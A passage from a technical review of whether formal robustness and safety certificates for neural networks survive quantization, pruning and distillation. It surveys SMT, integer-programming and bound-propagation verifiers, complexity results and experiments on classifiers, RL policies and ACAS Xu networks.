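| 4 or more | 5/16 | Yes | Yes |

With three bits, 5/16 lies exactly halfway between 1/4 and 3/8 and rounds up. The first property therefore holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three, and the reverse is true of the second. If the value is a score and the threshold is where the decision changes, the network can likewise lose robustness and regain it as bits are added.

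Quantization can change whether a network is robust even when it leaves every weight unchanged. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a network with four hidden neurons whose weights all fit into one fractional bit, so only the rounding of neuron outputs matters. Around one input, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust and the version with two is not. Around another input, only the version with two is robust. The trained digit classifier is also robust around some images at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

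So a proof for an 8-bit network doesn't cover a 16-bit version of the same network, even though the 16-bit version is closer to the full-precision original.

The rounding rule matters as well as the number of bits. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, describe a network that computes

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and must never output less than 2.7. At x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498 the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits it drops to about 2.69, which violates the rule. The weights are whole numbers, so the inputs are what changed: cutting off their extra digits gives 47/64 and 31/64. Rounding them to the nearest step instead gives 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is then 2.75, which satisfies the rule. The two devices would use the same network and the same number of bits, but only one would be safe at this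 input.

### Changes that accuracy does not show

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a fairness property on a network that predicts students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Its inputs include the student's gender, the parents' education and whether the student took a preparation course. The property holds if any two students who differ only in gender receive predictions at most β points apart. The verifier encodes two copies of the network, one for each student, and looks for a pair of such students whose predictions differ by more than β. The researchers raised β until no such pair remained.

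The smallest proven limit on how much gender changes a prediction was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. Average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points with no clear trend, and was highest at 10 bits. A certificate with a 16-point limit would therefore hold at 8 bits and be false at 7, even though average error was slightly lower at 7 bits. The experiment doesn't compare these limits with one for the full-precision network, but it shows how much a worst-case property can deteriorate when average performance doesn't.

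Robustness can deteriorate in the same way. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained digit classifiers while simulating low precision, which kept accuracy nearly constant, at 96.80% for a 4-bit network and 97.08% for a 6-bit network of the same shape. They then searched for the largest radius at which each network was robust around a given image. The average was 5 grey levels for the 4-bit network and 9 for the 6-bit one. These averages cover only the images that the verifier settled within two hours, which were 59 out of 100 for the 4-bit network and 68 out of 100 for the 6-bit one. The two networks were also trained separately, so part of the gap may not come from rounding.

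Huang and colleagues compared four digit classifiers with their quantized versions and found that the originals resisted attacks better at small radii, while the quantized versions did better at large ones. However, they counted an image as safe if the verifier reached no verdict, which happened more often with the quantized networks. Unfinished verification may therefore explain some of the quantized networks' apparent advantage at large radii.

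### Verifying the quantized network itself

The direct solution is to prove the property again for the integer arithmetic that the device uses. Verifiers for ordinary ReLU networks can't do this just by loading the rounded weights, because they rely on the network being linear once every ReLU's state is fixed. A quantized neuron's output rises in steps, so it isn't linear even then.

Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Their formula represents each number as a fixed-length string of bits and has three parts.

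1. The input lies in the certified region.
2. Every neuron's value follows from the previous layer by the device's own steps: multiply, add, shift right to drop the extra fractional bits, add the bias, and clip.
3. The output violates the property.

A satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for the exact integer computation. The variables need to be wide enough to prevent overflow, since the product of two 8-bit numbers takes up to 16 bits and adding 784 such products takes about 10 more.

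The order in which the formula performs those additions greatly affects solving time. Hardware adds the products one at a time to a running total. Repeatedly splitting the sum into halves gives the same result, but it cut the median solving time at 6 bits from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Above 6 bits, every problem that used the running total exceeded the 16-hour limit, while the median time with the split sum roughly doubled with each added bit, reaching almost 9 hours per image at 10 bits. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the method proved the network robust on 99% of the tested images at 6 bits but timed out on all of them at 7 bits or more.

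Henzinger and colleagues reduced the solver's work by first computing intervals for every neuron. If a neuron's sum can't be negative in the region, for example, the formula can omit the case where the ReLU outputs 0. They also gave each variable only as many bits as its interval requires and reused the results of multiplications. Since 6x is 3x shifted by one bit, a solver that has computed 3x can get 6x with almost no extra work.

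On a 6-bit digit classifier, the new method's median time for a solved problem was 5 seconds, compared with 8,803 for the earlier method. Part of the speedup came from replacing one component of the solver, which by itself cut the earlier method's median to 2,798 seconds. At a radius of four grey levels, the new method solved 54 of 97 problems, and the earlier one solved at most one. Most of the improvement came from removing impossible ReLU cases. Without that technique, the new method solved 88 problems across all radii instead of 318, while switching off either of the other two techniques reduced the total by only two or three.

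### What the PSPACE-hardness result covers

Henzinger and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation for the slow progress when they proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Deciding whether a full-precision network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so the theorem seems to imply that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder, which is how Sena and colleagues describe it.

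The actual theorem is narrower. Its proof starts from a logical formula in which some variables are marked "for all" and others "there exists", and builds a network that uses numbers 2ᵏ bits wide, wide enough for each to store a complete truth table. Here k is the number of "for all" variables. The input to the problem stays short because it gives the width in binary. For k = 20, the width takes 21 binary digits, but each number has over a million bits. The property being verified must also combine these numbers bit by bit, which ordinary linear inequalities don't do.

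Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out which parts of this construction affect the complexity. With linear properties, the verification problem is NP-complete, whether the input is an already quantized network or a full-precision network with a target number format. With bit-level properties, it is still NP-complete if the network is already quantized. For fixed-point numbers, it becomes PSPACE-complete only when a bit-level property is combined with a full-precision network and a separately stated bit width. For general floating-point formats, that combination is PSPACE-hard, but its exact complexity class is unknown.

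Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to the richer language for properties and not to quantization. Their own results suggest that it depends on both the language and whether the network is quantized, since the richer language makes no difference for a network that is already quantized.

One can check a proposed counterexample to an 8-bit network's robustness by running the network on it, so the verification problem stays in NP. Quantization therefore doesn't move verification into a harder complexity class. But problems in the same class can differ enormously in practical difficulty, and the larger share of unresolved cases among Huang and colleagues' quantized networks suggests that full-precision and quantized verification do.

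### Integer programming

QVIP replaces the SMT formula with an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. It gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable for every value the neuron can output, and requires exactly one of that neuron's variables to be 1. A 6-bit unsigned output has 64 possible values, so each neuron can need 64 variables. Interval analysis removes the values the neuron can't reach in the region. The encoding remains exact, so the method is sound and complete.

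Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' SMT-based verifier on 6-bit networks. On problems that both could solve, QVIP was about 100 times faster. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a radius of four grey levels, QVIP solved 81% of the problems within two hours each on a single thread, while the SMT-based verifier solved none. At the same radius, QVIP solved only 20% on a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

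Lower precision didn't make verification easier. At a radius of six grey levels, QVIP solved every problem for the 8-bit version of the two-layer network, in half a second on average, but only 4% for the 6-bit version. The likely reason is that the 8-bit network was more robust. Zhang and colleagues found that problems are hardest when the radius is close to the largest at which the network is robust, and six grey levels was probably well below that limit for the 8-bit network. Choosing fewer bits to help the verifier could therefore make verification harder.

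These early tools assumed that every number is an integer divided by a power of two. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, instead stores a real number γ as round(γ/s + z), where the scale s can be any positive number and z is the integer that represents zero. Huang and colleagues' verifier, EQV, was the first to model PyTorch's scheme exactly. It uses two inequalities to require that a neuron's integer output lie within half a step of the unrounded result, so it doesn't need to list every output value.

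EQV first bounds the neurons and searches for a counterexample by following gradients, and it runs the integer program only if neither settles the problem. The gradient of a rounding operation is almost always 0, so the search rounds values on the way forward and ignores the rounding on the way back. The table shows EQV's results on 100 test images with a limit of 30 minutes each. (The images missing from the first network's totals are presumably ones that it misclassifies.)

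| Radius in grey levels | One hidden layer of 100: robust / not robust / no verdict | Two hidden layers of 512: robust / not robust / no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 88 / 1 / 11 |
| 8 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 16 / 2 / 82 |
| 12 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| 16 | 33 / 57 / 8 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

EQV handles the larger network well at small radii, but at a radius of 8 grey levels, about 3% of the pixel range, it leaves 82 images undecided. Running the integer program and the bound computations on 20 parallel threads gave an improvement of less than 10%.

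For neural policies, the neuron counts in this literature can be misleading. Of the 890 neurons in Giacobbe and colleagues' classifier, 784 are input pixels and only 96 are hidden. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but 300 ReLUs in six layers. EQV's largest network has more hidden neurons, at 1,024, but the ACAS Xu network is much deeper, and a rule about distant intruders covers a far larger share of the input range than changing pixels by a few grey levels. None of these experiments shows that a quantized controller like ACAS Xu would be practical to verify.

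*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who flips individual bits in the network. This requires separate verification because a certificate for the quantized network covers only the stored values it was proved with. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes, as VeryDiff does, to analyse quantization error.

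For much larger networks, the main alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. *ARQ* (2024), which presents a method for choosing the precision of different parts of a network, notes that many deterministic certification techniques have worked only on small networks and datasets, and that smoothing currently scales best. Smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, because its certificate is statistical, with a small probability of being wrong, and applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network.

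### Making the quantized network provable by design

An engineer can train a quantized network so that a simple proof about it succeeds. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) does this with the interval method from the first section, adapted to integer arithmetic. For each layer, the method computes the lowest and highest possible sums, then rounds and clips both bounds exactly as the device would. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the new bounds still enclose every possible value.

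Suppose a device multiplies a stored input by a weight stored as 5, divides the product by 16 and drops the fraction. If the input lies between 10 and 12, the product lies between 50 and 60 and the output is always 3, so rounding removes the uncertainty. If the input lies between 12 and 13, the product lies between 60 and 65 and the output can be 3 or 4, so rounding widens a range of less than a third of an output step to a whole step.

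During training, the method adjusts the weights to improve these worst-case bounds as well as the network's decisions. Training needs gradients, so the method ignores rounding in the backward pass, as EQV's search does. An image is certified for the quantized network if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Lechner and colleagues also provide a complete verifier that, unlike the SMT and integer-programming methods, can run on graphics processors. Completeness is possible in principle because a quantized network has finitely many inputs, although letting each of 784 pixels change by even one grey level allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images.

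They achieved the best results at the time for certified quantized classifiers, but they also report that low precision makes this kind of training difficult. The method produces a new network with a new proof rather than preserving an existing certificate, so any other property verified for an earlier network needs to be checked again.

An engineer who wants to keep the existing network can choose the number of bits for each layer so that a particular property survives. Zhang, Chen and Sun (2024), in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, present a tool called Quadapter that does this by working backwards from the property. For each layer, it looks for values from which the rest of the network is guaranteed to produce an acceptable output. Computing the full set of these values is too hard, so Quadapter uses mixed-integer programming to find a subset. It then chooses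 the fewest bits that keep the quantized layer's values within that subset.

For example, the property of the toy network from the first section holds whenever h₁ is greater than 2h₂, and in the certified region h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is 0. If rounding can change each hidden value by up to e, the property still holds as long as 1.5 − e is greater than 2e, which means e is below 0.5. One fractional bit for the hidden values is enough, because rounding to the nearest half changes a value by at most 0.25.

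The same choice would have failed the 2τ condition. An error of 0.25 in each hidden value can change o₁ by 0.75 and o₂ by 1, so τ is 1. The condition therefore requires a margin above 2, but the true smallest margin is 1.5. Quadapter's approach can succeed where the general condition fails because it checks only whether the errors could break this property.

Zhang, Chen and Sun used the tool to preserve robustness and the absence of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. The networks were image classifiers with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons, and quantization generally reduced their accuracy only slightly. Because the bit widths depend on the property, preserving a second property as well may require more bits.

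*CEG4N* (2022) instead searches for the fewest bits per layer that leave the network's decisions unchanged on a given set of inputs, using counterexamples to refine the choice. The original network's certificate holds for the quantized version only if that set covers the whole certified region, which a finite list of test images doesn't.

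## Does pruning weaken or strengthen a certificate?

Pruning can weaken or strengthen a certificate. Pruned networks are often much easier to verify, and pruning a classifier and retraining it can increase the number of images a verifier certifies. But deleting a weight can make a proved property false, as one of the four deletions in the toy network did. This can happen despite a theorem about neural policies that seems to rule it out, because the theorem concerns an upper bound on the harm an attacker can do, and the actual harm can rise while the bound falls.

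### Pruned networks are easier to verify

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with three hidden layers on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They then gave three verifiers (Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN) ten minutes per problem to find a change of at most 0.1 per pixel that makes the network misclassify an image, or to prove that no such change exists.

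They pruned the networks in two ways. Weight pruning deletes the smallest weights. Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons, chosen by a scaling factor that a training penalty pushes towards zero. After both kinds of pruning, they trained the network further to recover accuracy. The table gives the results for the digit networks at the heaviest pruning level. Marabou was run on 19 verification problems per network, and the other verifiers on 20.

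| Network | Hidden neurons | Solved by Marabou | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by ERAN | Robustness to a simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.2% |
| Small, 90% of weights deleted | 112 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 34.6% |
| Small, 76% of neurons deleted | 27 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 17.0% |
| Large, unpruned | 224 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| Large, 90% of weights deleted | 224 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 40.5% |
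| Large, 80% of neurons deleted | 44 | 18 | 14 | 19 | 15.1% |

Neuron pruning helps these verifiers more, even though it leaves more weights (9,624 in the small network, against 5,290 after weight pruning). Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers creating variables and constraints for every neuron, most of which remain when only weights are deleted. A faster, incomplete version of ERAN, which only computes bounds, benefits more from weight pruning. Its average time on the small digit network fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with weight pruning and to 0.40 with neuron pruning. Moderate pruning helped much less. The tools could still solve only one of the problems on the large digit network after half its neurons were deleted.

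The digit networks that were easiest to verify were also the easiest to attack. The counts of solved problems don't reveal this, because a verifier solves a problem either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. (On the clothing pictures, robustness was below 8% for every network, and pruning had no consistent effect on it.)

Very sparse networks also caused numerical problems. In some runs, Marabou stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample exists, while MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers. Guidotti and colleagues suspected that matrices with many zeros had made the calculations unstable, and MIPVerify's developers confirmed this for their tool. The researchers counted these runs as unsolved, but a less careful user could have recorded Marabou's answers as proofs.

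### Certified accuracy can rise

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how many images a verifier can certify before and after pruning. They used a seven-layer image classifier, 200 test images per dataset and a limit of 300 seconds per image. In each of 16 rounds, the standard method deleted the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their initial values and retrained the network. About 3% of the weights remained at the end.

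The experiments used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and certified training, which optimizes the provable bounds. These results are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, when each pixel can change by up to 2/255 of its range.

| Training | Weights kept | Plain accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 100% | 54.1% | not reported | 43.0% |
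| Certified | 13% | 61.0% | not reported | 50.1% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |

With certified training, pruning improved both plain and certified accuracy. With adversarial training, it raised certified accuracy by 22 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13. The true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because a certificate proves robustness and a successful attack disproves it. That share is between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between 23.5% and 55.4% for the pruned one. The pruned network is easier to certify, but it could be more or less robust than the original.

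The comparison also favours pruning somewhat, because Li and colleagues verified the network after every round and reported the round with the highest certified accuracy. The 7-point gain with certified training is an average over five training runs and is probably too large to come from this selection alone. At a pixel change of 8/255, however, the same method gained only half a point.

These results don't show whether an existing certificate survives pruning, because Li and colleagues reset the weights to their starting values after each round. Every pruned network was therefore newly trained and needed its own proofs. They also tried fine-tuning the trained weights instead, which is closer to what an engineer with a verified network would want. The certified results were always worse than with resetting, and accuracy tended to collapse by the third round.

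### Why fewer uncertain neurons help

The ReLUs that slow verification are the uncertain ones, whose inputs can fall on either side of zero. A verifier that doesn't split such a ReLU into two cases has to replace it with straight-line bounds. If the input ranges from l to u, the usual upper bound is the line that rises from 0 at l to u at u. When the input is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the line allows an output of up to

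−l·u / (u − l).

This slack is 0.5 for an input range from −1 to 1 and about 0.17 for a range from −0.2 to 1. A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero has no slack. Later layers can magnify the slack, so a few early neurons whose inputs can fall on either side of zero can make a proof fail.

Li and colleagues found that the share of uncertain neurons generally fell as they pruned more. They linked this drop to the loss of plain accuracy under adversarial training, since a network with no uncertain neurons is linear over the region.

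Deleting a weight narrows the range of a neuron's input, because each weight adds its absolute value times the width of the range it multiplies. But deleting a weight can also shift the range. Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The input ranges from −0.6 to −0.2, so the neuron is always off. Deleting the weight on x₂ changes the range to −0.1 to 0.1, which is half as wide but includes zero, so the neuron could be on or off. Most pruning methods reduce this uncertainty only as a side effect. Li and colleagues added a training penalty that targets it directly, which raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.1% to 51.2%.

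A verifier's problem can also be simplified without changing the network. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) tests verifiers that leave always-on neurons out of their calculations. Omitting these neurons makes the verifiers faster but can lower the share of images they certify, because it discards some of the constraints that tighten the bounds.

### What the theorem about policies proves

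Pedley and colleagues' certificate is an upper limit, α·c·L·ε, on the reward an attacker can take away by altering a policy's observations by up to ε. They prove that deleting weights from the policy never raises this limit.

1. The lost reward is at most α times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities.
2. That change is at most c times the change in the network's outputs.
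3. The outputs change by at most L·ε, where L is the product of one norm per layer.
4. Each layer's norm is the smaller of two numbers. One is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The other is the square root of its largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum. Both depend only on the sizes of the weights, so setting a weight to zero can't increase either of them, and L can't increase.

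The proof is sound, but it doesn't support Pedley and colleagues' conclusion that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". L is an upper limit on how much the network magnifies a change, and the limit can fall while the true magnification rises.

A layer with the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] is a counterexample. It outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and it magnifies every change in its input by exactly √2, or about 1.41. Its norm in step 4 is 2. Setting the last weight to zero changes the outputs to x₁ + x₂ and x₁. The norm falls to √3, about 1.73, but the largest true magnification rises to about 1.62. For example, an input change of (0.85, 0.53), which has length 1, used to change the outputs by (1.38, 0.32). It now changes them by (1.38, 0.85), because the deleted weight no longer cancels part of the change in the second output.

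The toy network's hidden layer is this same matrix multiplied by 5. Deleting any one of its four weights lowers the layer's norm from 10 to 8.66, but deleting the weight from x₂ to h₁ still breaks the certified property.

If an engineer deleted every weight, L would be 0 and the certificate perfect, because the policy would ignore its observations and an attacker could not influence it. A car with such a policy would hold the same steering angle, or choose it at random from a fixed distribution, whatever was in front of it.

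Pedley and colleagues account for this loss of performance in a separate theorem, which compares the pruned policy under attack with any reference policy not under attack. The pruned policy's shortfall in reward is at most the sum of three terms: the original policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost through pruning, and a limit on how much an attack can reduce the pruned policy's reward. The middle term depends on the size of the deleted weights and on how sensitive the outputs are to them. Pruning can therefore raise the total even though it never raises the last term.

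The main theorem applies only to a fixed set of weights. Pedley and colleagues note that further training can enlarge the weights and raise L again. Because the theorem's bound can be loose, they also offer a tighter one based on how strongly the outputs respond to changes near a particular state. Pruning can raise this tighter bound. For a policy consisting only of the two-by-two layer above, it would rise in proportion to the true magnification, which increases from 1.41 to 1.62.

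The main bound is even looser for the policies in their own experiments. These policies choose continuous actions with a little random noise added, so c depends on the noise. At the noise level used, a standard deviation of 0.1, c is about 4 instead of 1/4. The bound is then informative only if L·ε is below about 0.0025, compared with about 0.04 in the earlier calculation. The smallest disturbance they tested was 0.05, so L would have to be below about 0.05. The policy's intended action could then move only a twentieth as far as its observation, and a controller that keeps a walking robot upright almost certainly reacts much more strongly than that.

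### Pruned policies under attack

Pedley and colleagues measured reward under four kinds of attack instead of computing the certificate. They trained policies for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, three simulated robots that learn to move forward. Each policy had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and they did five training runs per setting. They pruned gradually while training continued, so the theorem doesn't cover the whole process.

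The table shows the results for magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. A score of 1.00 equals the unpruned policy.

| Task | Best share pruned, according to the text | Best share pruned, according to the results table | Average score under attack | Score of the worst training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30–50% | 30% | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Walker2d | 30–50% | 70% | 1.24 | 0.53 |
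| HalfCheetah | 50–70% | 90% | 1.23 | 1.00 |

On average, pruning increased the reward under attack by about a quarter, but this overstates the benefit because the best pruning level was chosen after the fact. The best levels are also uncertain. According to the text, robustness on Walker2d collapses beyond 50% pruning, but in the results table the best level is 70%.

The worst training runs are less encouraging, scoring below the unpruned baseline in 7 of the 12 combinations of three tasks and four pruning methods. The lowest score was 0.22, on Walker2d with a variant of magnitude pruning. Pedley and colleagues cite these figures as confirmation that the gains persist across training runs, but most of the figures are evidence against this. It is unclear whether the baseline is the worst unpruned run or an average, and if it is an average, some shortfall is to be expected. An engineer deploys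 a single policy, so if a method improves the average of five runs but sometimes produces a much weaker policy, the engineer still needs to check the one being deployed.

### Verifying a pruned policy in its environment

In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) check each pruned policy. Their method, VERINTER, needs a mathematical model of the environment that includes the probability of every outcome of every action.

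1. Starting from the initial state, follow the policy's chosen action in each state and list every state it can reach.
2. Give the resulting system to Storm, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event such as a collision.
3. Delete some of the policy's weights and repeat both steps.

The properties checked this way are closed-loop. In one experiment, Gross and Spieker cut all the connections from a single input so that the policy could no longer use it.

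| Task | Input removed | Property | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Passenger's x-coordinate | Completes two jobs | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | px₀ | Crosses the road | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | x | No collision | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | Selling price | No bankruptcy | 1 | 1 |

In a fifth task, Crazy Climber, the policy avoided falls before pruning, and removing an input apparently made no difference. (The paper gives the probability of "no fall" as 0 both before and after, which probably means the probability of a fall.)

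Removing one input did no harm in some tasks, but in Avoidance it raised the chance of a collision from 32% to 75%. The only change was to delete weights, which can't raise the norm bound L, so checking L would not have revealed the failure in Avoidance.

Safety also doesn't decline steadily as more weights are deleted. In the Taxi task, deleting about 42% of the first layer slightly increased the probability of completing two jobs. The unpruned policy completes them with certainty, so this must have been a partial recovery from an earlier drop. A policy that is safe at 30% and 50% pruning may therefore be unsafe at 40%. In the same task, deleting the smallest weights preserved safety at higher pruning levels than deleting weights at random.

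VERINTER's results are exact for the model of the environment, but the method has to list every reachable state, so it suits small simulated environments better than a real vehicle. Each result also covers only one property. For example, the taxi policy that no longer uses the passenger's x-coordinate still completes two jobs, but it could have become more likely to run out of fuel.

### Pruning that provably changes nothing

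An engineer can also use a verifier to decide what to prune. If the verifier shows that a ReLU is off throughout the region of interest, deleting it changes no output there. If the ReLU is on throughout the region, it is linear there, and the engineer can merge its weights into the next layer. The smaller network computes exactly the same function over the region, so every certificate within the region survives, however small its margin.

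In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used integer programming to find neurons that are always active or always inactive across all possible images. They searched for inputs that switch as many neurons as possible into a state not yet seen, and stopped when they had proved that no such input remained. In digit classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without losing accuracy. Without the penalty, there was almost nothing to remove.

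The size of a connection's weight was a poor guide to whether it was safe to delete. Serra and colleagues removed some connections with weights among the largest 1% in the network without any effect. At the same pruning level, magnitude pruning would have kept about 18% of the connections that their exact method removed, and deleted others that matter.

For networks too large for the exact search, they also tried removing every neuron that never switched state across the training images. Only about 1% of those neurons switched state across the test images. That error rate may be acceptable for accuracy, but the shortcut gives up the guarantee, because one wrongly removed neuron can change the output somewhere in the region.

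In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) applied the exact approach to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without changing the output for any possible input. They then allowed small errors by replacing nearly settled ReLUs with linear functions and adding up the effect on the outputs. The proved error limit was 2.64 with 4.6% of the neurons removed and 525.1 with 4.9% removed, though they describe these limits as far from tight. Such a limit can serve as τ in the margin condition, but 525.1 would void most certificates.

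Many more neurons can be removed if each pruned network only has to cover a small part of the input space. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight, which gives 32,768 boxes, and pruned a separate copy of the network for each box. In a random sample of 50 boxes, they removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons. Most of these removals leave every score unchanged, but the rest, which account for 12.3 of the 82.5 percentage points, preserve only the network's final choice. A certificate about which advisory the network chooses survives both kinds of removal, but a certificate that the "clear of conflict" score stays below 1,500 may not survive the second.

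The method speeds up each decision but doesn't save memory, since the device has to store thousands of small networks and select the right one for each input. An engineer who needs one small network has to prune more aggressively and then recheck the old certificate. How much of the original proof still helps varies widely. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) pruned a fifth of the connections in small digit classifiers, and the share of proof steps that remained valid ranged from less than 20% to more than 80%.

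## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's certificate?

A distilled student does not inherit its teacher's certificate. It needs its own proof, or a proved bound on how far its outputs can differ from the teacher's. Standard distillation provides neither, because it only trains the student to approximate the teacher's outputs on a finite set of examples.

### Agreement at the training examples

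Suppose a teacher has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its margin is 1 for every x. The certified property is that the margin stays above 0. A student trains on eleven examples, x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and ends up with the margin

s(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.53) + 200·ReLU(x − 0.55) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.57).

The student network has three hidden neurons. Its margin is 1 up to x = 0.53, falls to −1 at 0.55, and is back at 1 from 0.57 onwards. The student matches the teacher exactly at all eleven examples but violates the property between 0.54 and 0.56.

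A hundred random tests would miss this violation about 13% of the time, because it takes up only 2% of the range.

The dip is possible only because the student's margin changes steeply. Every x lies within 0.05 of an example, so a margin that is 1 at every example needs a slope of at least 20 to reach 0 in between. If an engineer could prove that the student's Lipschitz constant is below 20, the eleven matches would be enough to prove the property. However, this approach needs far too many examples when the student has more than a few inputs.

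Real students lose robustness in a similar way. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained students to imitate robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on unaltered images only. Accuracy under attack fell from 72.4% for the teacher to 30.7% for the student at a pixel change of 2/255, and from 42.5% to 0.5% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by one to two points, so the students would have looked better than their teachers on an ordinary accuracy test.

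*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports a better outcome. Its students acquired most of a robust teacher's accuracy under attack through plain distillation, although this was measured in tests and not proved. One possible reason for the better outcome is the temperature, a setting that controls how much a student learns from the scores of the losing classes. It was 30 in that work and 1 in Melis and colleagues' experiments.

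### The KDIGA theorem

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for conditions under which a student is provably as robust as its teacher. Their method, KDIGA, trains the student to match the teacher's input gradient as well as its outputs. The input gradient describes how fast the network's loss changes as each input changes. The training loss has three parts:

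1. the student's cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax share it gives to the correct class;
2. the difference between the student's and the teacher's softmax shares;
3. the difference between the input gradients of the two networks' cross-entropies.

The theorem states that if the teacher's decision is constant within a distance δ of every example, then so is the student's. It assumes that the student's total loss is exactly zero on every example and that both networks are linear throughout each certified region. The two networks then have the same scores at each example and, because their gradients match, the same slopes. A linear function is determined by its value and slope at one point, so the networks agree throughout the region. The output difference bound τ is therefore 0, and any certificate for the region carries over.

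The three-neuron student shows why the theorem needs linearity. Its slope is 0 at every example, like the teacher's, but its output bends at 0.53 and violates the property.

No student can satisfy the theorem's perfect-student assumption. Cross-entropy is zero only if the softmax probability of the correct class is exactly 1, which finite scores cannot produce. The assumption also contradicts the theorem's proof, which requires that probability to differ from 1 because otherwise the gradient term is zero whatever the slopes are.

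Dropping the first part of the loss doesn't fix the argument when there are three or more classes. Suppose both networks give the classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at some input x. The teacher's scores are constant, while the student's score for class 2 rises with a slope of 50 and its score for class 3 falls equally fast. These slopes cancel in the gradient of the cross-entropy (0.1·50 − 0.1·50 = 0), so the student matches both the teacher's outputs and the input gradient of its loss at x. But the student's score for class 2 starts only ln 8, or about 2.08, below its score for class 1, and overtakes it once x has increased by 0.042. To rule this out, the student would have to match the gradient of every score separately.

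The linearity assumption rarely holds either, since a certified region usually contains ReLUs that are on for some inputs and off for others. Where it does hold, the theorem is unnecessary because linear programming can verify the student directly. The theorem's conclusion also covers only the regions around training examples, not the new inputs a deployed network will receive.

Shao and colleagues also prove a bound that holds without these assumptions. It limits how far the two networks' cross-entropies can differ near an example, and it grows with each network's departure from linearity. For the KDIGA student on CIFAR-10, its departure alone averaged 4.9 at a pixel change of 8/255. A cross-entropy below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees the correct label, so a bound this large can't certify a typical image.

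In tests, matching gradients helped a great deal, but most students of robust teachers were still much less robust than their teachers. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Teacher and student | Change per pixel | Teacher | Plain distillation | KDIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 0.003 | 59.4% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 0.01 | 49.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
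| CIFAR-10, WideResNet to MobileNetV2 | 4/255 (0.016) | 72.3% | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet to MobileNetV2 | 8/255 (0.031) | 56.7% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

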